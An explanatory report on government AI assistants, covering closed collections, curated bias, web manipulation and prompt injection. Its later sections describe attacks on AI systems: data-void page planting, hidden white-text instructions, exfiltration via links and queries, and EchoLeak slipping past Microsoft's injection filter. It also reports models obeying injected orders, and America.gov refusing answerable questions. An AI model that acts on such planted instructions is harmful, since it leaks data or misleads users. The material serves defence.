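US doctrine already requires current target data, according to Just Security. An optional vetting step also checks the intelligence behind a target, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone started it before the strikes on Iran. A warning that commanders can dismiss is weaker than a block that a named officer has to override with a written reason. A block can still become a formality if officers override it hundreds of times a day, so someone should monitor how often they do.

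### Alerts and outside checks

An alert can prompt a review as soon as a source changes. This is easy to set up when one institution controls both the source and the collection, as with GOV.UK Chat. But nobody notifies a foreign military when a building becomes a school. Software can compare new satellite images with old ones, though most of the differences it finds, such as a repaired roof or a parked lorry, won't matter.

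Too many alerts make each one easier to ignore. In Minab, the reported warnings seem to have covered Iranian targets in general, so they gave officers little help in deciding which records to recheck first. The analyst's 2019 note was about one building and would have been much harder to dismiss. To be useful, a note like that has to be attached to the target's record and appear in every system that uses a copy of that record.

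Some targeting experts have proposed automatically comparing the database with public services such as Google Maps and having a person review any mismatch. This could catch cases like Minab with little effort. But public maps also go out of date, and an enemy could label a base as a school, so a mismatch should prompt a person to look at the site, not change the record automatically. A match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the map and the database may rely on the same old source. Looking up individual targets online could also reveal them, so an agency would do better to download the map of a whole country and compare it inside its own network.

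A confirmed error should also prompt a search for others like it, starting with records of the same age and origin. After a noteworthy strike, Defense Intelligence Agency analysts almost always review all relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered this review of the Minab strike by early July, and that Central Command had restricted access to interviews that could have helped commanders avoid similar mistakes. A US official disputed the criticism and told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace the usual review.

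## Who decides what a closed collection contains, and how does that tilt the answers?

The military's entry for the school in Minab was wrong because nobody had updated it. Edits can also make a collection misleading, and an assistant limited to that collection will repeat them with an official link. A collection can be tilted without anyone intending it, as the omissions in the US Department of Labor's tables showed, but whoever controls it can also tilt it on purpose.

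### Four points of control

The people who run a closed collection decide which documents enter it. They can also remove or rewrite documents later, and so can the people who maintain the original pages, who are often a different team. Someone who edits a department's website may change what an assistant tells the public without knowing the assistant exists.

Ranking is a third control, and it is powerful because the model reads only a few passages. Suppose it reads three. The best matches from a benefits department score 0.84, 0.82 and 0.81 for similarity to the question, and the best from an ombudsman who handles complaints against the department score 0.85, 0.83 and 0.80. The model then reads two passages from the ombudsman and one from the department. If the operator adds 0.05 to every departmental page, perhaps because those pages are usually more current, the department's scores rise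 to 0.89, 0.87 and 0.86. The model then reads only departmental passages, even though the ombudsman's pages are still in the collection.

Finally, the operator can tell the system what not to discuss. It can do this in the system prompt, which is text the operator adds to every conversation, or with a separate filter that blocks a question before the model receives it.

A user who sees only the answer can't detect any of this. The links work, and the pages behind them support what the assistant wrote. The user would notice a missing document only if they already knew about it. A rewritten page normally shows only its current text, and a ranking adjustment isn't visible. The user can see a refusal, but a ban, a failed search or chance could all produce the same wording.

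### America.gov's first two days

The US government's chatbot, America.gov, shows how hard these causes are to tell apart. It launched on 29 September 2026. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House's National Design Studio built it and the General Services Administration runs it. It uses Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, draws on about 29,000 government websites and links to the source pages for each answer.

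Several of the America.gov chatbot's first answers contradicted President Trump, who lost the 2020 election and still claims to have won it. ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026) quotes a reply that official sources "do not show that widespread fraud changed" the outcome. Its answers also attributed recent warming largely to human emissions and cited the constitutional bar on anyone being elected president more than twice.

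This is some evidence that a large collection with many authors is hard to tilt, since thousands of officials wrote those pages under several administrations. But it doesn't prove independence. The chatbot also called the Pentagon the headquarters of the Department of Defense, a name Trump has tried to replace with Department of War, and that answer may simply have come from pages nobody had updated.

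The answers then changed more than once. The table combines that report with two others: *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026), from a political commentator's newsletter, and *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6* (Lotz, 2026).

| Time | What users got | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September, around the launch | Answers on the 2020 election and other disputed claims | ABC News |
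| While Trump was still speaking | Refusals to answer "political questions", including whether Trump had been impeached | ABC News |
| That afternoon | A refusal on grocery prices, which it had answered in the morning | Legum |
| That evening | Answers to similar questions again | Legum |
| 30 September, morning | Refusals for some users on the 2020 result, while others learned that Joe Biden had won | Lotz |
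| 30 September, late afternoon | Answers much like the first ones | Lotz |

The refusals began within hours of the launch, though some accounts date them to the second day. The chatbot didn't refuse every topic that might embarrass the president. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that on 30 September it declined to discuss past elections but still rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever.

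The White House told reporters that America.gov would "continue to be updated" with accurate and reliable information, without confirming or denying that anyone had changed its instructions. The General Services Administration did not immediately respond when Lotz asked about the chatbot's guardrails (its rules on what to answer).

Experts gave Lotz both benign and political explanations. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, said such questions may be near the limit of what the model treats as too political, so chance determines how it replies. Gemini and Grok may also handle the same question differently. America.gov stores some answers for up to two hours, so a user may receive a reply written earlier for someone else. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, agreed that chance could be responsible but said the guardrails could also be shaping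 the output to suit the president or his party.

The cause is not established. Legum describes the chatbot as "censored", but a refusal followed by an answer a few hours later fits every one of these explanations. The refusals clustered soon after embarrassing headlines, which looks suspicious, but reporters were also asking far more political questions than usual then, and they were more likely to publish a refusal than an ordinary answer.

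Repeated testing could have narrowed down the cause. If the chatbot refused a question 30% of the time by chance, the probability of ten refusals in a row would be 0.3^10, or about six in a million. A tester would have to use identical wording and wait more than two hours between attempts, because otherwise the system might return the same stored refusal ten times. Even a clear result would show only that something had changed, not who changed it or why.

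Keeping a government chatbot out of politics is reasonable, since few people would want public money to pay for a machine that argues for the party in power. But that reason doesn't apply to election results, which are official records. The chatbot even declined to answer Lotz's question about what official documents record about the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, which it should be able to answer from its collection.

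### When the official page changes

A refusal can prompt a user to look elsewhere, but a rewritten page gives no such signal. On 19 November 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, replaced the scientific information on its page about vaccines and autism. *CDC Website Changed To Include False Claims That Link Autism And Vaccines* (Goodman, 2025) reports that the new text said the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" was not evidence-based because studies had not ruled out a link with infant vaccines.

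For decades, the scientific consensus has been that vaccines do not cause autism (KFF, *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty on Vaccines*, 2025). No study can rule out an effect of every conceivable size, so the same sentence could appear on a page about almost any medicine and any illness. It misleads because readers will take it as a sign of real scientific doubt. *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported in August 2026 that research under the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had still produced no evidence of a link.

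Suppose a parent asks an assistant limited to federal health pages whether vaccines cause autism. The rewritten page matches the question almost word for word, so it ranks near the top. A rule that favours newer pages, which normally guards against outdated information, pushes it higher. The model very likely learned the scientific consensus in training, but its instructions limit it to the retrieved text. It therefore reports that studies have not ruled out a link and cites the CDC, and the reply passes a groundedness check.

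The rewritten page kept its old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", with an asterisk and a note explaining that the heading remained because of an agreement with a senator. Software that splits pages at their headings would give the model a heading and a paragraph that contradict each other, which makes the reply harder to predict because it could follow either one.

This is a prediction based on the design, and the result would also depend on the rest of the collection. An autism researcher told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that most of the CDC's other information on autism was still accurate. America.gov promises answers "only from official government sources", and Gounder reports in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* that its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. Yet when Legum checked Trump's claim that the country required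 72 childhood shots, the chatbot correctly explained that the CDC only issues guidance. One rewritten page affects the answers to questions that lead to it, but may not change answers drawn from related pages.

Those questions can still matter a great deal. KFF found in April 2025 that 63% of American adults had heard the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine was proven to cause autism. Most people were unsure whether to believe it, and they are probably the most likely to ask an official source.

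Governments can legitimately rewrite many of their pages. When ministers raise the earnings limit for Carer's Allowance, the new page is correct because the government sets that limit. But what a government publishes doesn't change whether vaccines cause autism or who won a past election. A closed collection of official pages is therefore much safer for questions about government rules than for questions about facts the government doesn't decide.

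### Country notes in asylum decisions

Asylum decisions involve both kinds of question. The government has the authority to state the law on who qualifies, but whether a person would be safe in Eritrea is a factual question about conditions there. British officials answer such factual questions largely from country notes written by the Home Office, which also decides the claims.

In 2015, the Home Office's guidance on Eritrea became much more optimistic, suggesting that many people who had left illegally, often to escape open-ended military service, could return safely if they paid a tax and signed a letter of apology. The guidance drew heavily on a Danish government report, and an academic interviewed for that report objected publicly to how it used the interview. Refusals of Eritrean claims rose sharply, and most of the people who appealed won. In *MST and Others* (2016), the Upper Tribunal,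 which hears asylum appeals, found that people of military age who had left illegally would generally be at risk if they returned. An assistant that searched only the Home Office's notes in 2015 would have given officials the optimistic view and cited the notes as support.

The Independent Advisory Group on Country Information, which works under the immigration inspectorate, asks outside specialists to compare individual notes with their sources and with other evidence. The group can recommend corrections but not order them, and the inspectorate publishes the reviews along with the Home Office's replies.

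David Bolt, then the chief inspector, raised a more basic problem in *An inspection of the Home Office's production and use of Country of Origin Information* (2018). The notes combined information about a country with the department's policy on claims from it. Bolt thought that inexperienced officials under pressure to decide quickly would probably treat the policy as binding. Retrieval could make this worse, because a short policy conclusion will often match an official's question better than the pages of mixed evidence behind it.

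The Home Office has since trialled an AI tool, Asylum Policy Search, that finds and summarises material in its country notes. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) estimated that the tool saved officials 37 minutes per case, which is substantial in a system with a long backlog. But a faster search doesn't make the notes more accurate, and officials who get a quick summary may be less inclined to look at what the United Nations or human rights groups have published.

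### How far curated systems disagree

Ranking can change results even when nobody has a stake in the answer. In *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact* (2017), the law librarian Susan Nevelow Mart ran the same 50 searches in six legal databases and compared the first ten results from each. On average, 40% of the cases appeared in only one database, and only about 7% appeared in all six. The searches covered published decisions from the same jurisdictions, so most of the disagreement probably came from how each company's software interpreted the searches and ranked the cases.

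Some of the disagreement between the databases came from differences in quality. About 67% of Westlaw's results and 57% of Lexis's were relevant, compared with roughly 40% for the other four, and a database that returns many irrelevant cases will disagree with the rest. The study also predates the current AI tools, and it doesn't show that any database's results favoured one side in a dispute. But a model that read only the first ten results would have based its answer on largely different cases depending on which supplier the agency had chosen. A lawyer using one database couldn't have seen this, so Mart's method of running identical searches in each database is still useful to anyone buying such a system.

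### The case for having a curator

An agency wouldn't necessarily do better without a curator, since open web search leaves the selection to a search company's ranking. In the Icelandic test, the researchers couldn't establish why the original web answers never cited the public broadcaster. Their list of trusted sites also left it out, but anyone who read the list could see the omission, and adding one line would have fixed it.

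A public curator is also identifiable and answers to a superior. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the official record of the British assistant, names the organisation and team that own it, gives a contact address and lists the Director of Products and Services as the senior official responsible. Members of parliament can summon that person, and auditors can ask for the files. A search company does not have to explain to a legislature why it ranked one page about a benefit above another.

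Critics could also respond quickly to the CDC rewrite because the page was public. Senator Bill Cassidy and leading autism organisations criticised it within days, according to KFF Health News. On 23 November, Larson (2025), a toxicologist, sent the health department a formal request for correction, objecting to the page's statements one by one and demanding its removal. Critics could all read the same text and compare it with the old version. If the change had been made in an assistant's ranking or instructions, each critic would have had only a few screenshots of answers, as the reporters did with America.gov.

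However, a right to complain does not guarantee a correction. The department that received Larson's request oversees the agency that had published the page. Accountability through elections is also slow, and an elected government may itself want the tilt. The argument for a curator therefore depends on how strong the checks on that curator are.

### Making the choices visible

An agency can start by publishing inclusion rules that outsiders can test. If the rule is "all current guidance on these domains, except these document types", a charity that finds its local council's pages missing can point to the rule and ask why. "Reliable sources" is too vague, because nobody can show that a page breaks it. The agency should also publish the list itself, since a list can depart from its rule, as the Icelandic one did when it classed a pro-European campaign group as a news outlet.

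Afterwards, a change log should record each document that staff add, remove or substantially rewrite, with the date, the reason, who approved the change and the earlier text. It should also cover ranking rules and banned topics, because changing either can alter answers even when the documents stay the same. For America.gov, a log showing whether a new instruction was added on the afternoon of 29 September would have settled much of what reporters and experts could only guess at.

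Publishing the exact wording of every filter could help people get around them, so an agency might release each filter's topic and date and show the wording only to an auditor. An intelligence service would have to keep most of the log secret, but an inspector with clearance could still read it.

Most readers won't go through a long log, so the agency should also test the effect of each change. It can ask the assistant the same set of questions before and after the change, and have a person check every answer whose meaning has shifted. That person would immediately notice if an answer about vaccines and autism had gone from "no" to "studies have not ruled it out." Someone outside the team that made the change should then decide whether new evidence justifies it. For the CDC page, that reviewer would have found no study to support the change.

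Outside reviewers should choose some of the questions and keep them private, or the agency could tune the assistant to pass. They also need more power than the asylum advisory group has. A department might have to publish a reply within a set time, and the assistant could meanwhile attach a notice to any answer that relies on a disputed page. A veto over the text would go too far on policy questions, which elected ministers are entitled to decide, but a notice would only show readers that qualified people disagree.

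Refusals are the easiest to improve. An assistant can show one message when its search finds nothing and another when the operator has ruled out the topic, with a link to the published list of such topics. The second message can also link to the official record, so someone who asks America.gov who won the 2020 presidential election could get the National Archives' table of electoral votes.

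## How does false or weak material on the web get into official answers?

Anyone can publish a web page, and an assistant that searches the web may read it the next day, whereas only people with access can skew a closed collection. In the Icelandic test by Einarsson and colleagues, most of the web pages that reviewers flagged were weak rather than fake. Pages containing invented facts can do more damage, because an official assistant that repeats those facts presents them as government advice.

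False material reaches answers by three main routes. Someone may plant a page for AI systems to find. A topic may have so little good coverage that a search returns only poor pages, which researchers call a data void. Many pages, increasingly written by machines, may repeat a single claim until it looks well supported. These routes often combine, since planting is easiest in a data void and repetition makes a planted claim look confirmed.

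### Planting a page where there is little else to find

In 2026 the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website about which technology journalists were best at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota contest he had made up. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating the result as fact, he told Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. The work took about 20 minutes, according to Germain's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*. He also invented several traffic police officers famous for hula-hooping, and Google's AI summary described two of them when his interviewer searched for them while recording the interview.

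The choice of topic helped. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that almost nobody searches for hot-dog-eating journalists, so his page had hardly any competition.

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested the same weakness systematically in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*. They invented 56 harmless claims, checked that the web barely covered the subject of each, and published one page per claim. One page claimed that small aircraft are always red, credited this to a made-up professor and tied it to the 2026 Singapore Airshow. The team then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each claim in neutral, excited and sceptical tones.

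The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers, and nearly all of these both used its content and linked to it. Only 26.8% of the answers that used its content included a warning, so about 22% of all answers repeated the invented content without one. Sceptical questions helped only slightly, and the experiment found no large difference between the three systems.

Whether a search engine had a record of the page mattered a great deal. The team put 20 of the pages on a website more than six years old and 21 on new sites that they submitted to Google by hand. They left the other 15 for search engines to discover. Pages in the first two groups appeared in 42.3% of answers. Because those groups make up 41 of the 56 pages, they account for the whole 31% (0.423 × 41/56 ≈ 0.31), so the other 15 pages must have appeared in almost no answers. That is only mildly reassuring, since submitting a page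 takes a few minutes.

Ordinary questions would produce a much lower rate, because the researchers chose topics with no competing material. The one claim they attached to a heavily covered news story appeared in only one of nine answers. The experiment also assumed that somebody had already persuaded the user to ask about the claim. A post in a parents' forum might persuade a member of the public, but an official may need no persuading, because looking up unfamiliar names in complaints, asylum claims or suppliers' bids is part of the job.

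Before writing the pages, Guerra and colleagues studied which page features were associated with retrieval when ChatGPT searched for answers to 282 difficult research puzzles. The odds of retrieval were roughly twice as high for pages that used technical terms accurately or gave statistics near the top, and about a third higher for pages that cited sources. The odds were slightly lower for pages with a named author, date and contact details. These are correlations from one system, and the results may differ for benefits questions. But a language model can invent statistics and citations in seconds, and careful readers also take them as signs of quality.

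### How changing rules and names open gaps

The experiment used five types of data void that Golebiewski and boyd had identified in ordinary web search. The government examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Type of void | Example given by Guerra and colleagues | What it could look like in government |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | False claims about who was behind a 2017 mass shooting in Texas, published before official information | A new rule, in the first hours after its announcement |
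| New term | "Algorithmic sanctuary zones", a made-up phrase | A fake grant with an official-sounding name |
| Outdated term | "Heart balm actions", an old type of lawsuit, given a new meaning | The former name of a benefit |
| Alternative wording | "Dual-proof login" for two-factor authentication | A nickname for a tax |
| Loaded question | Why governments use 5G towers to push people into rural areas | Why a benefit that still exists has been abolished |

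The breaking-news and outdated-term gaps can cause trouble without an attacker. When a rule changes, the web may hold one correct page and hundreds that were correct the day before, and an assistant that uses an old page gives an outdated answer. Tests should count these errors separately from invented answers taken from planted pages, because the two need different remedies. Better use of dates could prevent outdated answers but may not catch a planted page, which can show a current date.

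Governments have an advantage here because they know about their own changes in advance. A department can publish a new rule before it takes effect and keep a page under a benefit's old name that points to the benefit that replaced it. It can't do much about gaps on subjects it doesn't control, such as events in another country.

### Why five citations may be one source

Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to beat Germain with an article that put her first in a later contest in Paris. The AI system she targeted still named Germain as champion. Germain suspects that other pages had strengthened his claim by then, including several blog posts and his own BBC article, which repeated the claim to explain that it was false. An assistant could have cited his website, the BBC and a blog for the same invented result.

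A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a claim has a 1% chance of being true before anyone searches, and a page is four times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. If k pages reached their conclusions independently, then:

odds after the search = odds before the search × 4^k

With five independent pages, odds of 1 to 99 become 1,024 to 99, a 91% chance that the claim is true. But if four of the pages copied the fifth, k is 1 and the odds are only 4 to 99, or about 4%, even though the reader still sees five links.

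Identical copies of an article are easy to detect, but a language model can reword or translate it at almost no cost. Lawfare describes how a false story can spread through fringe outlets until AI systems that summarise the web reinforce it. *Whose Facts Win?* found that some models tend to side with whichever claim is repeated most, which makes them especially prone to this.

To count sources properly, someone has to trace each page back to where its writer got the claim. Pages that share an unusual name, an odd figure or a mistake probably have a common origin. Even when the publishers are honest, ten newspaper reports of one press release count as one source, although a reporter who phones someone to check it adds a second.

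### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. It republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and produces nothing original, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes how a new language model was trained, cites a count of more than 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024. Yet The Decoder reported that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. This mismatch led researchers to suspect that the network was publishing for machines. They call the tactic "LLM grooming", flooding the web with claims so that models absorb them in training or find them in searches.

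In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and two colleagues ran their own test, published as *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), and found a far lower rate.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Systems tested | 10 | 4 |
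| Claims tested | 15 false stories that the network had spread | 5 of NewsGuard's claims, 3 well-known ones and 5 obscure ones |
| Questions | Full set not published | 13 yes-or-no questions, all published |
| Main result | 33% of answers repeated a false claim | 5% of answers supported a false claim and 8% linked to a Pravda site |

Alyukov and colleagues asked each question 32 times and got 416 answers, 34 of which linked to a Pravda site. None of those 34 were about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. The links appeared in 14 of the 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions and 20 of the 160 answers about obscure claims, one of which was that the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Reputable outlets have little reason to write about an obscure claim, so the network's own pages may be the closest match. The team therefore attributes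 most of these links to data voids and finds little evidence of successful grooming.

They also argue that NewsGuard inflated its figure by using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and by counting some answers that had identified a claim as disinformation. Their own test may understate the rate, because each question asked neutrally whether something was true, which is probably the easiest form to answer correctly. People who already believe a false story are more likely to ask why it happened. An agency can't use either figure, 33% or 5%, to determine how often its staff would receive a false answer.

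The two explanations are also less opposed than they sound. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a campaign aimed at voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas the Pravda sites republish pro-Kremlin material of every kind. That is a reasonable point about the network's intentions, but a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids without targeting them, and Guerra and colleagues later showed that one page can be enough. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) combines the two ideas, describing research that found hostile states may be targeting data voids to influence chatbots.

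Gemini produced 14 of the 21 false answers, while almost all the links to Pravda sites came from Copilot. Only four of the 21 cited a Pravda site to support the false claim. The other 17 must have come from other websites, uncited Pravda pages or the model's training data. Blocking the network's sites might therefore have prevented only a few of the errors.

A closed collection wouldn't remove claims a model picked up in training. The *TildeOpen LLM* team kept the network's sites out of its training data, but an agency that buys a commercial model usually can't check whether the supplier did the same.

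### The audits of 2026

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots in January on ten false claims in the news. The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time.

In July, the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard to test six web-connected chatbots on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They asked about each story twice, once neutrally and once as if it were true. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time on average. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled, all six corrected the false premise.

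NPR applied a strict standard that counted muddled answers as failures. Meta AI, for example, attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine Le Point. Le Point had never reported it, and the story came from a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI mentioned that it had found no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

The chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than both, and most of Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk the story. So an official who thinks they are just using a search engine may be copying from an AI summary, the least reliable of the three.

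The two audits tested different claims and products, so their similar failure rates don't show whether chatbots improved during the year. Google objected that questions like NPR's are rare. They are rare for the public, but an analyst who follows Russia or Iran may ask them every day.

Inaccurate answers also seem more common where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce, according to a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, cited by NPR. The language of the question can matter too. A study in Nature found that models described China's government more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English, and its researchers link this difference to state control of the media. NPR tested only in English, so its results may be too optimistic for an analyst who searches in the language of the country being studied.

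### Web search across the US military

The Pentagon launched its AI platform, GenAI.mil, on 9 December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini. The War Department (2025) said that connecting the model to Google Search "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations". The announcement gives no error rate or test result to support this.

*The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the platform had 1.7 million users by the end of August 2026, in a workforce of about 3 million. The Pentagon was adding versions of ChatGPT and Grok at that time. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff at the launch that AI should be part of their work "every single day".

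The Pentagon's claim is partly right. A model that can look things up has less need to guess, and in the legal tests described earlier, the best model passed far more questions with search tools than without. But search also exposes the model to material that other people have made up. If each of the 1.7 million users asked one web question a month and one answer in a thousand drew on a planted page, the platform would give 1,700 such answers a month.

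Most of the military's work is unclassified and fairly routine, so commercial manipulation may be a more common problem than foreign propaganda. The Pentagon has suggested that staff use Grok for market research before buying goods and services. Germain cites a study in which ChatGPT, when asked for the "best" product of some kind, relied about 44% of the time on a blog post by a company that had ranked itself first. A buyer who asked a similar question could receive a supplier's advertisement presented as neutral research.

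### The football match that never took place

On 16 October 2025, a safety group convened by Birmingham City Council decided that supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match at Aston Villa. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban, largely because of disorder around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam the year before. In a report for the group's next meeting, on 24 October, the police wrote that Maccabi had last played in the UK against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but the two clubs did not play each other that day.

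The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by members of parliament, records three explanations from the chief constable at the time for where the match came from. In December he told the committee it came from "social media scraping". In January he said it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. Six days later he wrote to confirm that it had come from Microsoft Copilot. The committee found that nobody had told him this before he gave evidence in January, and saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised.

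It isn't clear whether the error came from a web page or from the model. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter from the chief inspector of police forces, quotes an interviewee who called it "an AI hallucination", but doesn't identify any page that Copilot had read. Gizmodo reports that Microsoft couldn't reproduce the error, but this is weak evidence because web results and a model's answers can both change. West Ham did play that day, against the Greek club Olympiacos. The real date with the wrong opponent suggests that the model mixed up two facts, but a mistaken web page could have led to the same error. A saved copy of the question, the answer and its links would probably have shown where the error came from.

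The invented match can't have caused the original ban, because it first appeared in a report written a week later. But a senior officer had already sent the group a letter about the disorder in Amsterdam on 10 October, and the committee found that some of the letter's questionable claims came from an AI search. The letter claimed, for instance, that people had been thrown into the river, though it isn't certain that this claim came from Copilot. Dutch police told inspectors that one person had been thrown into a canal, and that he was a Maccabi supporter. Cooke notes that the letter's inaccuracies would have been in commanders' minds when they recommended the ban.

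People also made mistakes without AI. The October report stated that 5,000 Dutch officers were deployed. The Dutch police said the true number was 1,200 and that they had mentioned 5,000 when talking about a different match, in Paris. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had shaped the force's view of the fans, even though it had reviewed more accurate official Dutch reports. Copilot gave officers more claims that they were inclined to accept, but it didn't create that bias.

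The force's intelligence unit should have checked the report, but some of the material never went through the unit, and its commander wasn't involved in writing the report. Checking a list of past fixtures would have quickly shown that the match was invented.

Giving the police a closed collection wouldn't have prevented this by itself, because an officer can open Copilot in another window and paste its answer into a report. If the force later added that official report to a closed collection, an assistant could retrieve the invented match and cite the police as its source.

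## Can a retrieved document give the model orders, and does a closed collection prevent it?

Retrieved text can contain instructions to the AI system as well as false statements like the one about the football match that never took place. The system may follow these instructions without the user seeing anything unusual. This problem, called prompt injection, seems to be the clearest reason to prefer closed collections, since strangers can write web pages but can't normally edit an agency's files, although many closed collections also contain a lot of text that strangers wrote.

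### Why a model can mistake text for an order

Older software has a similar weakness. In an attack called SQL injection, someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this by sending their own command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models don't separate instructions from data. A model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text it has received, whoever wrote it. Developers can label the retrieved text as data and train the model to give instructions in it less weight. This makes the model less likely to follow those instructions, but it doesn't create a firm boundary, so David C thinks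 prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

Suppose a resident asks a council's web-searching assistant when the village library opens on Saturday. The library's volunteers run a page with the right hours, but one of them has added a line as a joke, asking AI systems to mention the volunteers' cake sale in every reply. The line is in white text on a white background, so human visitors don't see it. The search tool passes on only plain text, in which the hidden line looks like any other. The software then combines the council's instructions, the resident's question and the page into one input. Training has made the model good at following instructions in its input, so it may well reply that the library opens at ten and that there is a cake sale in June.

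Stripping out a page's layout before a model reads it makes the model more likely to follow injected instructions. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) took 100 real injections from live websites and asked 13 models to summarise four versions of each page. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs on plain text and 1.1% of runs on the page's full code, which shows where text is invisible. The 1.1% figure slightly understates the risk, because about a fifth of the full-code runs failed outright, mostly on pages too long for the model. In six runs, a model pointed out that the instruction was suspicious but still followed it.

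### Orders and false statements need different defences

Every statement in the reply about the library is true. The opening hours are right, the link works and the cake sale is real. A groundedness check would pass the reply, and comparing the page with other sources would only confirm the hours.

An agency can defend against false statements by tracing sources and checking dates, and against instructions by limiting what happens if the model obeys them. It needs both defenses because an assistant that can't send email may still repeat an outdated earnings limit, and one that uses only accurate pages may still obey an instruction on one of them.

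Khodayari and colleagues found 540 pages on one website containing instructions for AI systems to treat the page as the authority on its subject and to distrust all other sources. A model that followed these instructions would no longer weigh the evidence fairly, so asking it to compare its sources would be a poor safeguard. A person or a separate program would have to make the comparison.

### When an injection does serious harm

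*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the system reads text that an attacker could have written, has access to private data, and can send information out. Willison is a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection".

An assistant for benefits caseworkers might search the web, open claimants' files and send email. An instruction on a web page could then lead it to email a claimant's file to a stranger. If the assistant couldn't read outside text, it would never receive the instruction. If it couldn't open the files, it might still send an email, but the email would contain nothing secret. If it couldn't send anything out, it couldn't leak the file, although the caseworker might still get a distorted answer.

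The third condition is easy to miss because information can be sent out in many ways. Willison notes that loading an image or offering the user a link to click can be enough. A search query can also carry information out of an agency, as in Microsoft's Fabrikam example. Web search therefore tends to meet two conditions at once, because it brings in text from strangers and provides a way to send information out. An assistant that has web search and can also read confidential files meets all three.

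Systems that can act are dangerous even without private data, because an instruction might lead them to delete records or approve payments. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. Nobody notices for some time because the agent acts under its own trusted identity, which makes the records look legitimate.

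A closed collection removes the first condition, but only if the agency trusts whoever wrote each document in it. It also prevents data from leaking through web queries, though email and links may remain as routes. GOV.UK Chat is in a strong position because its collection consists of published government guidance and its output is a reply to the person who asked. An attacker would first have to get an instruction onto an official page, and the collection contains no case files to steal.

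The Romanian support assistant removes a different condition, because it runs entirely on the agency's premises and couldn't send data to an outsider. It also can't take actions itself. But it searches applicants' complaints, and if an instruction in one of them changed which repair script it recommended, an employee who trusted the recommendation might run the wrong script.

### Closed collections that strangers can write to

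In January 2025, the security company Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using an organisation's own emails and documents. The flaw, named EchoLeak, let an outsider extract any data that Copilot had gathered to answer a question. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that a single email was enough and that the recipient didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft finished its fix in May 2025, and Aim Labs published its findings that June.

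*EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral's case study of the flaw, reports that the email got past two of Microsoft's existing safeguards, a filter built to detect injection attempts and a measure that removes suspicious links. Although the weakness was demonstrated, Microsoft said that no attacker had reached customers' data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*.

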